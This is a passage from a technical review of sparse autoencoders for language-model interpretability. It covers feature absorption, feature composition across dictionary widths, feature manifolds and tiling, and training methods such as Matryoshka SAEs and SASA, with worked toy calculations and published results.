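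Absorption also makes a model's computations harder to trace. A path that would involve one general latent instead involves a different narrow latent for each absorbed word, so an explanation based on a few examples may not apply to others.

### Recovering the hierarchy from the gaps

One could reply that absorption hides the hierarchy without destroying it. The gaps are systematic, because the general latent doesn't fire where a particular narrow latent does, and the narrow latent's decoder column contains the missing direction. *A is for Absorption* suggests that researchers might allow absorption and use it to work out which concepts belong under which.

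In the toy model this works perfectly. The "dog" and "labrador" decoder columns have a cosine of 0.71, yet the "dog" encoder gives zero on a labrador. Overlapping decoder columns with an encoder that cancels the overlap are a sign of absorption that can be detected without labels. The missing activation is also easy to restore. On a labrador, the "labrador" latent fires at 1.41, and 1.41 × 0.71 = 1, the strength at which "dog" should have fired. In the partial case, adding the narrow latent's 0.78 to the general latent's 0.22 also gives 1.

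This is much harder in a real dictionary, partly because the overlap can be so small. The largest cosine in the *Llama Scope* simulation of 32,768 random directions was 0.09, which is within the range found for absorbing latents. Searching thousands of latents for such weak overlaps would therefore turn up many accidental pairs.

Absorption can be just as hard to see in the encoder. Suppose a "short" direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction. To stay off when "short" occurs, the "starts with S" encoder needs a negative component along the perpendicular part of "short" that is only 0.12 times as large as its main component. The encoder's cosine with its own decoder column would still be 0.99. Absorbing many words would make the two differ more, but the researchers caution that an encoder and decoder may also differ for other reasons.

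Firing patterns don't help much either. A fully absorbed pair never fires together, so any test that checks whether the parent fires wherever the child does will miss it. Such tests also accept false pairs. In one SAE from *Tree SAE*, a latent for words such as "Republican" and "Democrat" was accepted as the child of a latent that mainly responds to expressions of time, because the time latent also fired weakly on those words.

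A researcher can restore the activation by adding the contributions of all latents that overlap with "dog", but the result is just the SAE's reconstruction measured along the "dog" direction. This fills the gaps but also lets in interference from every latent that overlaps with "dog" by chance, which a sparse code should prevent. Avoiding that interference requires knowing which overlaps reflect a real hierarchy. Researchers can check this for first letters by looking at each word's spelling, but they have no such check for a concept without labels.

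## When separate concepts are merged: comparing dictionaries of different widths

Every labrador is a dog, so a "labrador" latent can include the "dog" direction without error. But the sparsity penalty can also merge independent concepts, such as a colour and a shape, into a single latent for "blue square". This is called feature composition, and it makes dictionaries harder to compare. A narrow latent in a wide SAE could be a finer version of a latent in the smaller SAE, a concept that the smaller SAE lacked, or a combination of concepts it already had.

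### Three colours and three shapes

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) illustrates composition with three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with one latent per colour and one per shape has six latents, and each coloured shape activates two of them. A dictionary with one latent per combination has nine, and each coloured shape activates only one.

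If the three colours and three shapes have perpendicular unit directions and all combinations are equally common, merging them lowers the loss from 0.20 to 0.14 at λ = 0.1, the same reduction as in the three-breed example. But merging widens the dictionary from six latents to nine, whereas dropping "dog" removed one. The difference between separate and merged dictionaries grows quickly with the number of values and attributes. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 separate latents or 100 merged ones, and five attributes with ten values each need 50 or 100,000.

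An SAE with only six latents therefore has a lower average loss, 0.20, if it keeps the concepts separate. If it instead used the six for combinations and left out three that include each colour and each shape once, it would have to approximate those three from latents that share their colour or shape, and the average loss would be about 0.38.

A wider SAE can use its extra latents for missing features or for combinations of features it already represents. By the arithmetic for Till's example, a latent for a combination lowers the loss more than a latent for a missing feature if the combination is at least about 15 times as common. If coloured shapes make up 1% of inputs, each combination occurs on one input in 900. A "blue square" latent then lowers the loss more once the most common missing feature occurs on fewer than about one input in 14,000. As a dictionary grows, the features it still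 lacks become rarer, so merging becomes the better use of a new latent.

Dorrell's test, which justifies a new latent when the residual is longer than λ, leads to the same conclusion. When "blue" and "square" both fire in an optimal L1 code, shrinkage leaves λ of each direction unreconstructed. These two remainders are perpendicular, so their sum has length 1.41λ and points towards "blue square". This is longer than λ, so the test justifies adding a "blue square" latent.

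As with partial absorption, merging works less well when the two concepts vary in strength. At λ = 0.1, if the strengths average 1 and differ by more than about 0.34, using the merged latent alone increases the reconstruction error more than it reduces the sparsity penalty.

### A toy model and its critics

*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* tested whether trained SAEs merge independent concepts. Each input contained one feature from each of two pairs, and a small network compressed the four features into two dimensions. The network arranged them like the points of a compass, with one pair at north and south and the other at east and west, so the four possible combinations lay on the diagonals, such as north-east.

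When the two features on an input always had equal strength, only one of five SAEs found any of the compass points. The other four learned directions between them. Changing the learning rate or penalty coefficient did not reliably fix this, and neither did adding Till's proposed penalty on similar decoder columns.

Commenters on the post pointed out that when the strengths are equal, every input to the SAE lies exactly on a diagonal, so the diagonals are the natural features of the data. Evan Anders, the first author, agreed that the dataset's true features were not the intended ones.

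In a second experiment the strengths varied independently, and the SAEs found the diagonals even more consistently. If the strengths a and b are uniform between 0 and 1, the activations of the compass latents sum to a + b, which averages 1. Those of the diagonal latents sum to √2 times the larger strength, which averages 0.94. Both sets of latents reconstruct the input exactly, so the penalty does slightly favour the diagonals here.

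In a third experiment, three-quarters of the inputs contained just one feature. More SAEs found the true features, but many still did not. By the same calculation, compass latents now need less activation than diagonal ones (0.63 against 0.77), so the sparsity penalty can't explain the remaining failures. Till had noticed in the first experiment that many SAEs ended with a higher loss than the lowest available, and suspected that they got stuck because there were so few dimensions.

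Two pairs are also a special case because four features form four combinations, so an SAE can learn the combinations instead of the features without a wider dictionary. The post predicts that SAEs will recover the true features when the groups are larger and each combination is rarer. One commenter recalled an earlier experiment with many more features and dimensions, in which some training settings recovered the original features perfectly.

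### Combinations that the model itself might make

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, warned about combined features for a different reason. Adding feature directions can't represent who does what to whom, because a duck perched on a capybara and a capybara perched on a duck would have the same sum. One of several proposed ways a network could distinguish them is to multiply the two feature vectors, which gives a table of all products of their entries, and compress that table to the original size. Every pair of features then has its own direction, so m features can become m² combined ones.

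Wattenberg and Viégas point to Bricken and colleagues' dictionary as a possible sign of this. It had one latent for prepositions in scientific text and another for prepositions in text about poetry, but none for prepositions in general. They also describe a milder mechanism, in which the network transforms one vector before adding it to the other, so each concept has two directions, one for each role. For example, a model might represent toxic content in the current word along one direction and toxic content in the previous word along another. An SAE that found both would seem to have split one concept.

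Leask and colleagues cite this paper for the prediction that the sparsity penalty merges features, but the paper's argument is about the model being studied and doesn't depend on the penalty. The difference affects how to judge a "blue square" latent, which is a product of the SAE's training if the model just adds "blue" and "square". If the model multiplies them, it has a "blue square" feature, and the latent correctly represents it.

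Decoder directions can help distinguish whether a model combines concepts by adding their vectors or multiplying them. Under simple addition, "blue square" has a cosine of 0.71 with "blue" and 0.5 with "blue circle". If the model multiplies the vectors and randomly compresses the products, both cosines should be close to zero. Wattenberg and Viégas, who describe their arguments as conjectural, hoped researchers would find a way to factor combined latents into their parts.

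### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching to find out what wider SAEs add. Each latent adds its own contribution to the reconstruction, so researchers can insert a latent from one SAE into another trained on the same activations. The change in reconstruction error then indicates whether the second SAE already captured that latent's information.

They trained eight SAEs on activations from GPT-2 small's residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output. All eight used the same L1 coefficient and the same amount of text.

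| Width | L0 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 35.2 | 2.72 |
| 1,536 | 39.5 | 2.22 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

Stitching a larger SAE into a smaller one has three steps:

1. For each latent in the larger SAE, find the highest cosine between its decoder column and any column in the smaller SAE. Below 0.7, the latent counts as novel. Above 0.7, it counts as a reconstruction latent.
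2. Add the novel latents to the smaller SAE.
3. Link each reconstruction latent to every latent in the smaller SAE with which its cosine exceeds 0.7. Wherever links join latents into a group, remove the group's members from the smaller SAE and put in their counterparts from the larger one.

In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask compare an SAE with 768 latents to one with 1,536. Of the larger SAE's latents, 657 are novel and 879 are reconstruction latents. They added each of these latents to the smaller SAE on its own. The error fell for 628 of the novel latents and rose for 29. It rose for 598 of the reconstruction latents and fell for 281. Most of the reconstruction latents repeat information that the smaller SAE already had, so adding them makes its reconstruction overshoot.

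One novel latent in the larger SAE fires on "make sure". The most similar latents in the smaller SAE respond to words like "suggest" and "note", to "surely" and "no doubt", and to security and privacy, with cosine similarities between 0.30 and 0.35. On tokens where the "make sure" latent fires, the smaller SAE's error is 0.59 higher than elsewhere, compared with 0.29 higher for the larger SAE, so the smaller SAE was missing something there.

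Random variation between training runs can't explain all the novel latents. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same width, 94% of latents had a counterpart above the threshold, but 57% did when the width increased from 768 to 1,536.

### What the swaps do

Adding novel latents raises L0 because more latents can fire. Swapping almost always lowers it because the larger SAE represents the same information with fewer active latents. The sparsity penalty should produce this reduction whether the counterparts are narrower versions of one latent or mergers of several.

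The effect of swaps on error is less clear. Leask and colleagues say in their main text that both steps lower the error on average, but they report in an appendix that swaps generally raise it. Bussmann and Leask also found that most individual swaps raise it. Both could be true if a few swaps lower the error by more than the many others raise it. That would fit the totals, since adding all the novel latents lowers the smaller SAE's error by just under 10%, while the full step from 768 to 1,536 latents lowers it by 18%.

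Bussmann and Leask also built dictionaries without the swaps. They started from the 768-latent SAE, went through the wider SAEs in turn and added only latents with no close match already in the dictionary. They then retrained the decoder. A dictionary of about 40,000 such latents had a lower error than the ordinary SAE with 98,304. But L0 rose steeply, reaching 109.7 with 10,485 latents, compared with about 44 for an ordinary SAE with 12,288.

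This shows roughly how much the reconstruction latents contribute. Ordinary SAEs keep L0 near 44 as they grow, and much of the added width seems to go towards keeping it there. The stitched dictionaries aren't necessarily better, since a weaker sparsity penalty would also have lowered the error and raised L0. One commenter recommended comparing SAEs only by the lowest error achievable at each L0.

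### Latents with several parents

Leask and colleagues found that some reconstruction latents in wider SAEs are related to several latents in the smaller SAE. They interpret this as composition, because each reconstruction latent would be related to only one if wider SAEs only split latents.

The 0.7 threshold makes such cases hard to identify. Suppose the smaller SAE has perpendicular latents for "blue" and "square". A latent's squared cosines with perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so if both cosines exceed 0.7, both must also be below about 0.714. "Blue square" is therefore linked to both parents only if it contains them in almost exactly equal amounts. With slightly more blue, it is linked to "blue" alone and looks like an ordinary split. Most latents linked to several parents will therefore have parents that resemble each other.

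A latent that merges three perpendicular concepts in equal parts has a cosine similarity of only 0.58 with each, so it would count as novel even though it contains nothing new. Measuring how the error changes when a latent is added is a partial check, but L1-trained SAEs reconstruct everything too weakly, so even a redundant latent can lower the error by making up some of the shortfall. This may be why 281 reconstruction latents lowered the error. As far as recombination is concerned, the count of novel latents is therefore an upper estimate of the number of new concepts.

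The threshold also depends on the model. Leask and colleagues repeated the experiment with two Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 and 33,000 latents, and found that the threshold between helpful and harmful additions was near 0.4. At that threshold, one latent could have up to six perpendicular parents. Bussmann and Leask called their choice of 0.7 somewhat arbitrary, though it is close to the point where adding a latent changes from mostly helping to mostly hurting.

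### Training an SAE on another SAE's decoder

Stitching compares latents one pair at a time, so it can miss a latent that contains a little of several others. Leask and colleagues therefore trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, to break decoder columns into parts. They trained it on the 49,152 decoder columns of one of the GPT-2 SAEs rather than on activations from the language model. The meta-SAE rebuilds each column from a dictionary of 2,304 directions, called meta-latents, using a BatchTopK rule that keeps an average of four meta-latents active per column.

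Many of the decompositions are easy to interpret. The column of a latent for Albert Einstein breaks down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, space and astronomy, German things, electricity, and words starting with a capital "E". A rugby latent breaks down into sports activities, sports leagues, Ireland, and words starting with "R". A latent for the Android operating system breaks down into mobile phones, operating systems, and Californian cities.

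To test such readings, Leask and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o-mini write descriptions of the latents and meta-latents. For each of 1,000 randomly chosen latents, they gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of its active meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent's own description from five options. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

The test is fairly easy to pass. The four wrong answers describe random latents, so recognising that one meta-latent concerns sport may be enough to pick out rugby. The test is also somewhat circular, because GPT-4o-mini wrote each meta-latent's description from information about all the latents on which that meta-latent is active, including the one to be identified later. The score therefore shows only that the meta-latents are related to the latent, not that they make it up.

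Many of the meta-latents are also close in direction to a latent in the ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-SAE's directions with the nearest ones from a smaller ordinary SAE and retrained only the encoder, the meta-SAE reconstructed the columns almost as well. They conclude that latents in larger SAEs are compositions of latents from smaller ones, so a larger SAE doesn't lead to a canonical set of features, one that is unique, complete and indivisible.

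### Parts of a concept or neighbouring directions

A readable decomposition could mean that the model builds "Einstein" from "scientist", "German" and "famous", or only that the direction for Einstein lies close to directions for related things. The decoder columns alone aren't enough to tell which is true.

The three breeds-only columns, with a cosine of ½ between every pair, came from a model that adds a "dog" direction to each breed's detail. A model with no "dog" feature, in which each breed has a single direction of its own, could produce the same columns. A meta-SAE is trained only on the columns, so its result is the same for both models. With a single meta-latent, the best fit is the average direction, which accounts for two-thirds of the columns' squared length. Someone would probably label that direction "dog" in either case.

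Some of the parts in the published examples look more like associations than components. Californian cities, for example, are not part of what an Android phone is, although the two often appear in the same articles about technology companies. A model could still use the association to predict text, but the decomposition alone doesn't show that it does. To test this, one would need to change one component inside the model and check that only the corresponding property of its output changes.

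Einstein is also a poor match for the blue square, because he has details that no other German scientist shares, and those details need a latent anyway. A blue square is only a colour and a shape, so a latent for it adds no information. Suppose that Einstein's details, taken together, and the general concepts "scientist", "German" and "famous" all have unit strength and perpendicular directions. Four separate latents need a total activation of 4, while a single latent for the whole needs only 2. Merging the general concepts into the latent for Einstein's details needs no extra width. A "labrador" latent that includes "dog" works the same way, except that Einstein has several parent concepts instead of one.

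The meta-SAE explains only 55% of the variance in the decoder columns, which supports the same conclusion. If most columns were pure combinations of two to four common parts, a meta-SAE with four active meta-latents should explain nearly all of the variance. The remaining 45% may be detail specific to each latent, or structure that a dictionary of 2,304 directions is too small to represent. The result is good evidence that latents in a wide SAE have much in common, but it doesn't show whether this comes from feature composition or from splitting, which also produces shared structure.

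A follow-up in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* compares meta-SAEs for ordinary BatchTopK SAEs with meta-SAEs for Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to keep general latents. This comparison helps to separate the effect of the SAE's training from the effect of the model. At the largest width, 36,864 latents, the meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the ordinary SAE's columns and 42% in the Matryoshka SAE's. The shared structure grew with width in the ordinary SAEs and stayed roughly constant in the Matryoshka SAEs.

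The difference of 13 percentage points suggests that some of the shared structure comes from how researchers train the SAE. The remaining 42% could be composition that the Matryoshka design fails to prevent, or reflect related directions in the model itself.

Merging should also matter in practice, because a researcher looking for "blue" would find it spread over several latents. Leask and colleagues looked for signs of this by training classifiers on the single most useful latent in each GPT-2 SAE, for tasks such as judging the sentiment of a review or the language of a text. Across eight datasets, accuracy did not vary consistently with width. In another test, they switched off the latents most relevant to one class and checked whether only that class's classifier got worse. Wider SAEs tended to do worse on this test, although the decline was uneven. As in the SAEBench comparison, the wider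 SAEs may have been less fully trained.

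## Concepts that vary continuously

Dog breeds are separate categories, so however finely an SAE splits "dog", one can ask whether its latents match the breeds. Temperature, colour and position within a line of text vary continuously and have no such sub-cases. A language model may represent a continuous concept with activations that lie along a curve or surface, which researchers call a feature manifold. An SAE can divide the manifold among several latents, but the concept itself doesn't determine how many there should be.

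### Circles and curves in activation space

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define a feature as needing several dimensions if no rotation and shift of its coordinates can separate them into independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. Dog breeds fail this test because a dog has only one breed, so two breeds never occur together. A circle passes because knowing one coordinate of a point leaves at most two possible values for the other.

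To find such features, the researchers clustered SAE latents for GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by decoder similarity and looked at what each cluster reconstructed by itself. In one GPT-2 cluster, the days of the week lay in order around a circle, and other clusters showed the same pattern for months and years of the 20th century. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to complete sentences like "Two days from Monday is". In early layers, moving only the circular part of the activation at "Monday" to another day's position changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation there.

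It is less clear whether the weekday circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday, which suggested that positions between the days represent times. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, reproduced the shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. The researchers also moved the weekday's activation halfway to the next day in prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large move in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

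Gupta and colleagues found that, in ordinary web text, activations for the days of the week formed seven clusters, one per day, after they subtracted the effect of the preceding words. A dictionary with seven latents would then suit the data and hide only the order of the days. The researchers note that days of the week are already discrete, and leave continuous concepts such as colour for later work.

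*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives a better example of a continuous concept. To predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width, a model must track the number of characters in the current line. In Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 follow a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. Replacing the activation's position in those six dimensions with the position for another count was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

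The dictionary in this study was a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers. Ten of its 10 million latents cover the curve. One fires at character counts of about 35 to 55 and another at about 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the counts increase. Two or three are active at a time, and together they reproduce the curve with only slight kinks. The boundaries between these ranges come from the dictionary, since nothing about a line of text changes at 45 or 55 characters.

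### Tiling a circle

Suppose a feature's activations are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, and n latents have evenly spaced directions in the same plane. If only the nearest latent fires, an input at an angle δ from its direction leaves a squared error of sin²δ. The angle is never more than π/n, and the average error is

½ − (n/4π)·sin(2π/n) ≈ π²/(3n²)

Doubling the number of latents therefore cuts the error to roughly a quarter. If two neighbouring latents may fire together, four or more latents reconstruct every input exactly, and adding more only reduces the penalty. With n latents, the average L1 norm is then tan(π/n)/(π/n), which approaches 1, the length of the input vector, as n grows.

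| Latents on the circle | Squared error, one active | L1 norm, two active |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.182 | 1.273 |
| 8 | 0.050 | 1.055 |
| 24 | 0.006 | 1.006 |
| 100 | 0.0003 | 1.0003 |

Both columns keep improving by shrinking amounts, and no row is a natural place to stop. A circle has infinitely many rays, so no dictionary reaches Dorrell's limit of one latent per ray. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* reports this tiling in trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty. The loss on a circle kept falling slightly until the SAE had dozens of latents.

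The number of pieces grows much faster when a feature varies in more ways. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* considers a feature that fills part of a sphere in d dimensions, with at most k latents active at once. If k is less than d, keeping the error below ε takes at least on the order of

(1/ε)^((d − k)/k)

latents. On a circle with one active latent, halving the permitted error doubles this bound. In six dimensions, halving the error multiplies it by 32 with one active latent and by 4 with two. Once six can be active, six directions are enough for any precision, or twelve latents, since a latent can't fire negatively. The character-count curve is an easier case, because it winds through six dimensions without filling any region of them.

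### Common manifolds and rare features

Latents that tile a manifold are not available for other features. To find out when this matters, *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* separates the loss into one term per feature and adds two power laws. With features ranked from most to least common, the i-th occurs with a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)), so a larger α makes rare features rarer. The loss for a feature with n latents falls as n^(−β). When β is small, each added latent reduces the loss only slightly, but the loss keeps falling as many more are added.

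Consider one common manifold among features that each need a single latent. If the manifold already has n latents, another one lowers the loss by an amount proportional to n^(−(1+β)). If the SAE has latents for the D most common of the other features, a latent for the next one lowers the loss in proportion to D^(−(1+α)). The best allocation makes these two gains about equal, so D grows as

n^((1+β)/(1+α))

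When β is smaller than α, this exponent is below 1. The gain from tiling then shrinks more slowly than the gain from finding another rare feature, and the manifold's share of the dictionary approaches 100% as the SAE widens. When β is larger than α, nearly all new latents go to new features.

In a simulation with α = 0.5 and a much smaller β, an SAE with 100 million latents discovered only 3 million features, while the other 97 million latents tiled one manifold. The same threshold applies when every feature is a manifold. For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary ten times as wide discovers only about five times as many features.

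For the circle, the part of the loss that tiling can remove falls as n^(−2), so β is 2, which is not a problem at α = 0.5. On a manifold with m dimensions, the spacing between n pieces shrinks as n^(−1/m) and the error shrinks as the square of the spacing, so β is 2/m. By this estimate, only manifolds with more than four dimensions would be a problem at α = 0.5. The experiments on spheres in six to eight dimensions found a much lower β, about 0.05, partly because the measured loss includes a sparsity penalty that tiling cannot remove.

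Estimates of α are even less certain. When the researchers ranked the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they fire, the frequencies fell with exponents of 0.57 and 0.74, which they interpret as an α of roughly 0.5 to 0.7. But in their model this exponent is 1 + α, so the same measurements would make α negative and any positive β harmless. Such a slow decline can't continue indefinitely, because the average number of active features would have no limit. Latent frequencies may also differ from feature frequencies because of absorption and tiling. A more speculative estimate, based on how language models improve with size, puts α between 0.07 and 0.34.

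### Features that vary in strength

All points on the circle are the same distance from the origin, but real features can be weak or strong. When the points ranged from radius 0.5 to radius 2, the loss stopped falling at about 2d latents, where d is the number of dimensions, which is enough for one latent in each of the positive and negative directions of every axis. This happened with both ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, even on manifolds that had taken up thousands of latents when the strength was fixed.

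The L1 penalty alone doesn't explain this, since it still favours one latent per ray. A more likely reason is that a ReLU latent has a flat boundary, so the range of angles it responds to depends on the input's strength. If 24 latents tile a circle and only the nearest should fire, each must respond only within 7.5 degrees of its direction. For inputs of strength 1, this puts the boundary at a distance of 0.99 from the origin. The same latent then fires within about 60 degrees on inputs of strength 2 and never fires on inputs of strength 0.5.

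TopK autoencoders, which these experiments did not include, avoid this difficulty because they compare latents with one another. In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, TopK autoencoders produced both outcomes on synthetic data. When 64 latents could fire at once, about 32 latents supplied 90% of the contribution to a 16-dimensional feature. When only 32 could fire, that number rose to 647. For a four-dimensional feature, it stayed near 8. The counts of 32 and 8 are about twice the number of dimensions, as in the ReLU experiments, so a TopK autoencoder may tile a feature only when it has too few active latents to represent the feature along fixed axes.

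Real features do seem to vary in strength. Engels and colleagues found that the largest variation within their weekday, month and year clusters was in intensity, so the full shape is closer to a cone than a circle. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* presents this as probably the strongest argument that manifolds don't crowd out rare features. The paper does not resolve which regime real SAEs are in, because the true feature frequencies and the shapes of real manifolds are unknown.

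### Evidence from trained dictionaries

If many latents tiled a manifold with few dimensions, their decoder columns would be almost parallel. For instance, 24 latents spaced evenly around a circle have a cosine of 0.97 with their neighbours. In Gemma Scope SAEs for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, the same researchers found few latents that close to another. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100, but in the one they examined, which had about 262,000 latents, the nearest neighbour of every such latent never fired in over 250 million tokens. An SAE for an image model had many more near-parallel columns, though these could be duplicates. The Gemma result is evidence against heavy tiling of simple curves, but latents that tile a manifold with many dimensions can be much farther apart.

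The character-count latents also suggest that tiling can stop getting finer as the dictionary grows. In a dictionary of 10 million latents, about ten covered the character-count curve, and Gurnee and colleagues found the same family in dictionaries of other sizes. They did see some splitting by line width, but that is a separate variable, so the split didn't divide the count more finely.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for tiling in five kinds of SAE trained on Llama-3.1-8B, including L1, JumpReLU and TopK. They added latents one by one to test whether a small, fixed group could reconstruct each manifold. On average, the reconstruction kept improving as the number of latents rose well beyond the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. Individual latents responded to limited, overlapping ranges of a concept, and some responded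 to more than one range. For calendar years, most SAEs had latents for the decade and others for the last digit, which fired once every ten years.

Real SAEs therefore divide manifolds among more latents than necessary. Whether this crowds out rare features depends on how the number of pieces grows with width. *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to answering this, using 844 Gemma Scope SAEs from all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. The geometry of a layer's activations predicted how quickly reconstruction improved with width. On 150 synthetic manifolds, the number of dimensions governed this rate, as the 2/m estimate suggests, and curvature governed the error left at the largest width. But reconstruction error for a whole layer can't show whether the added latents divided already represented manifolds more finely or represented new features.

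### Treating several latents as one feature

One response to tiling is to regroup the latents of a trained SAE. Engels and colleagues grouped them by decoder direction, but latents for distant parts of a manifold can have very different directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead fitted an Ising model, a statistical model from physics, to records of which latents fire together. It gives each pair of latents a positive or negative coupling, after accounting for how often each fires and for the influence of other latents. Strong couplings of either sign can indicate a shared manifold, because neighbouring latents often fire together while distant ones exclude each other.

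In a comparison on colours, days and temperature, these couplings clearly separated the three groups, but decoder similarity did not. Without labels, the method also found a group of latents for measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. Bhalla and colleagues still consider regrouping unreliable, because latents that respond to several unrelated things blur the pattern. Mutual exclusion is also ambiguous, because latents for labradors and poodles would rarely fire together even though breeds don't form a continuum.

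The other response is to build groups into the SAE. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* introduces SASA, whose decoder has blocks of several columns. The encoder calculates one number per column, and only the blocks with the largest overall activation stay active. This selection doesn't penalize using more columns within an active block, so replacing two coordinates with a single narrow latent has no advantage. A separate penalty discourages blocks from using more dimensions than they need.

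On GPT-2, SASA had 4,096 blocks of six columns, with 20 blocks active per token. The comparison SAEs had the same total number of columns and the same limit of 120 active columns per token.

| Measure on GPT-2 | SASA | Best comparison SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Full absorption, first letters | 8.7% | 21.4% |
| Mean absorption, ten concept families | 23.9% | 46.4% |
| Identifying the family member | 86.2% | 68.9% |
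| Language-model performance retained | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| Accuracy of predictions from written descriptions | 83.2% | 88.4% |

The families include weekdays, colours and animals. Their absorption score is somewhat biased towards SASA because the score treats a whole block as one unit but each ordinary latent separately. Identifying a family member, such as which weekday a text mentions, is a fairer test because both designs could use up to six columns. SASA's advantage there suggests that its blocks keep related values together. The lower scores in the last two rows show the tradeoff. Reconstruction is slightly worse, and a block's activity is harder to predict from a short description.

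The theory behind SASA guarantees a single block per feature only when each input contains one feature and that feature's activations cover a whole sphere evenly. But one block trained on GPT-2 responded to days, months, years and seasons, which occupied different regions of its six dimensions. A block can therefore represent a continuous concept without splitting it and still represent other concepts too.

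## Training methods that try to keep the general feature

Researchers have tried to keep general latents by changing an SAE's settings, its reconstruction target, its structure or its penalty. The simplest remedy is to train an ordinary SAE with a weaker sparsity penalty or a different width.

### Changing L0 or the width

Absorption falls as L0 rises, so a weaker penalty helps. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Sparse but Wrong* that an SAE trained with an L0 that is too low or too high mixes features.

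A small calculation shows how a low L0 can mix one concept into another concept's latent. Suppose that half of all dog inputs also involve a park, and that the model represents the park at half the strength of the dog, along a perpendicular direction. The dictionary has a latent for each concept, but only one latent may fire at a time. If "dog" fires, the missing park direction leaves an average squared error of 0.125. Adding a quarter of the park direction to the "dog" column lowers the error to 0.0625, but the "dog" latent then adds some of the park direction to the reconstruction of every dog input, even those without a park.

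If L0 is too high, the decoder columns no longer have to match the feature directions. Let g be the "dog" direction and p the "park" direction. The columns g − 0.2p and p − 0.2g can reconstruct a dog without a park exactly, provided that both latents fire. When L0 is high enough to allow this, training does little to push the columns toward g and p themselves.

Changing the width also has drawbacks. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues trained SAEs of several widths on a small language model trained on children's stories. With 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including the names "Lily" and "Sue". With 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on those two names, which had latents of their own. Training SAEs of several widths and picking the best for each task takes a lot of compute and leaves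 the general and specific latents in separate dictionaries.

### Nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, put those dictionaries inside one another. The main version in Bussmann and colleagues' experiments has 65,536 latents in a fixed order. The first 2,048 form the smallest dictionary, the first 6,144 the next, and so on through 14,336 and 30,720 to the full width. Each dictionary must reconstruct the activation without help from later latents, and the loss adds up the five errors:

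L = Σ ‖x − x̂_m‖², for m = 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536

Here x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m latents. One encoder computes all the latents and one BatchTopK rule selects the active ones, so the five reconstructions differ only in how many of the active latents they include. A further term, common in TopK autoencoders, keeps latents from becoming permanently inactive.

An example with only two nested dictionaries shows why this discourages gaps. The inner dictionary contains "dog", the outer one adds "labrador", and the input is a labrador with activation g + b. In an ordinary SAE with an L1 penalty and λ = 0.1, absorption lowers the loss on this input from 0.20 to 0.14. In the nested version, the inner dictionary can only use "dog" to reconstruct the labrador, so the inner error rises from 1 to 2 if "dog" stays off. The total loss, including the penalty at both levels,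 then rises from 1.30 to 2.14.

The protection depends on "dog" and "labrador" belonging to different groups of latents. If both are in the same group, every reconstruction that can use one can also use the other, and training favors absorption as much as before. Bussmann and colleagues found results consistent with this when they varied the number of nested dictionaries. Three dictionaries led to more absorption than five. Ten led to slightly less than five, but worsened the language model's predictions more and made the latents harder to interpret.

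### Results for Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data in which the features form a known tree. An ordinary SAE showed the usual absorption, while the Matryoshka SAE kept parent latents on when their child features occurred and recovered directions close to the true ones. On the children's stories, a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents kept a general latent for female names alongside latents for "Lily" and "Sue".

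They then compared Matryoshka SAEs with ordinary designs of the same width on activations from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B.

| Measure at an L0 of 40 | Matryoshka | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate, first letters | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Latents needed per letter | 1 | 3 |
| Variance explained | 70% | 72% |

Each probing classifier used only the single most relevant latent for its task. The 35 tasks included identifying a person's profession and the language of a text. Matryoshka SAEs beat BatchTopK at every L0 and had the best results of any design at low L0. Their scores on most tests improved or held steady as the width grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while those of other designs often fell.

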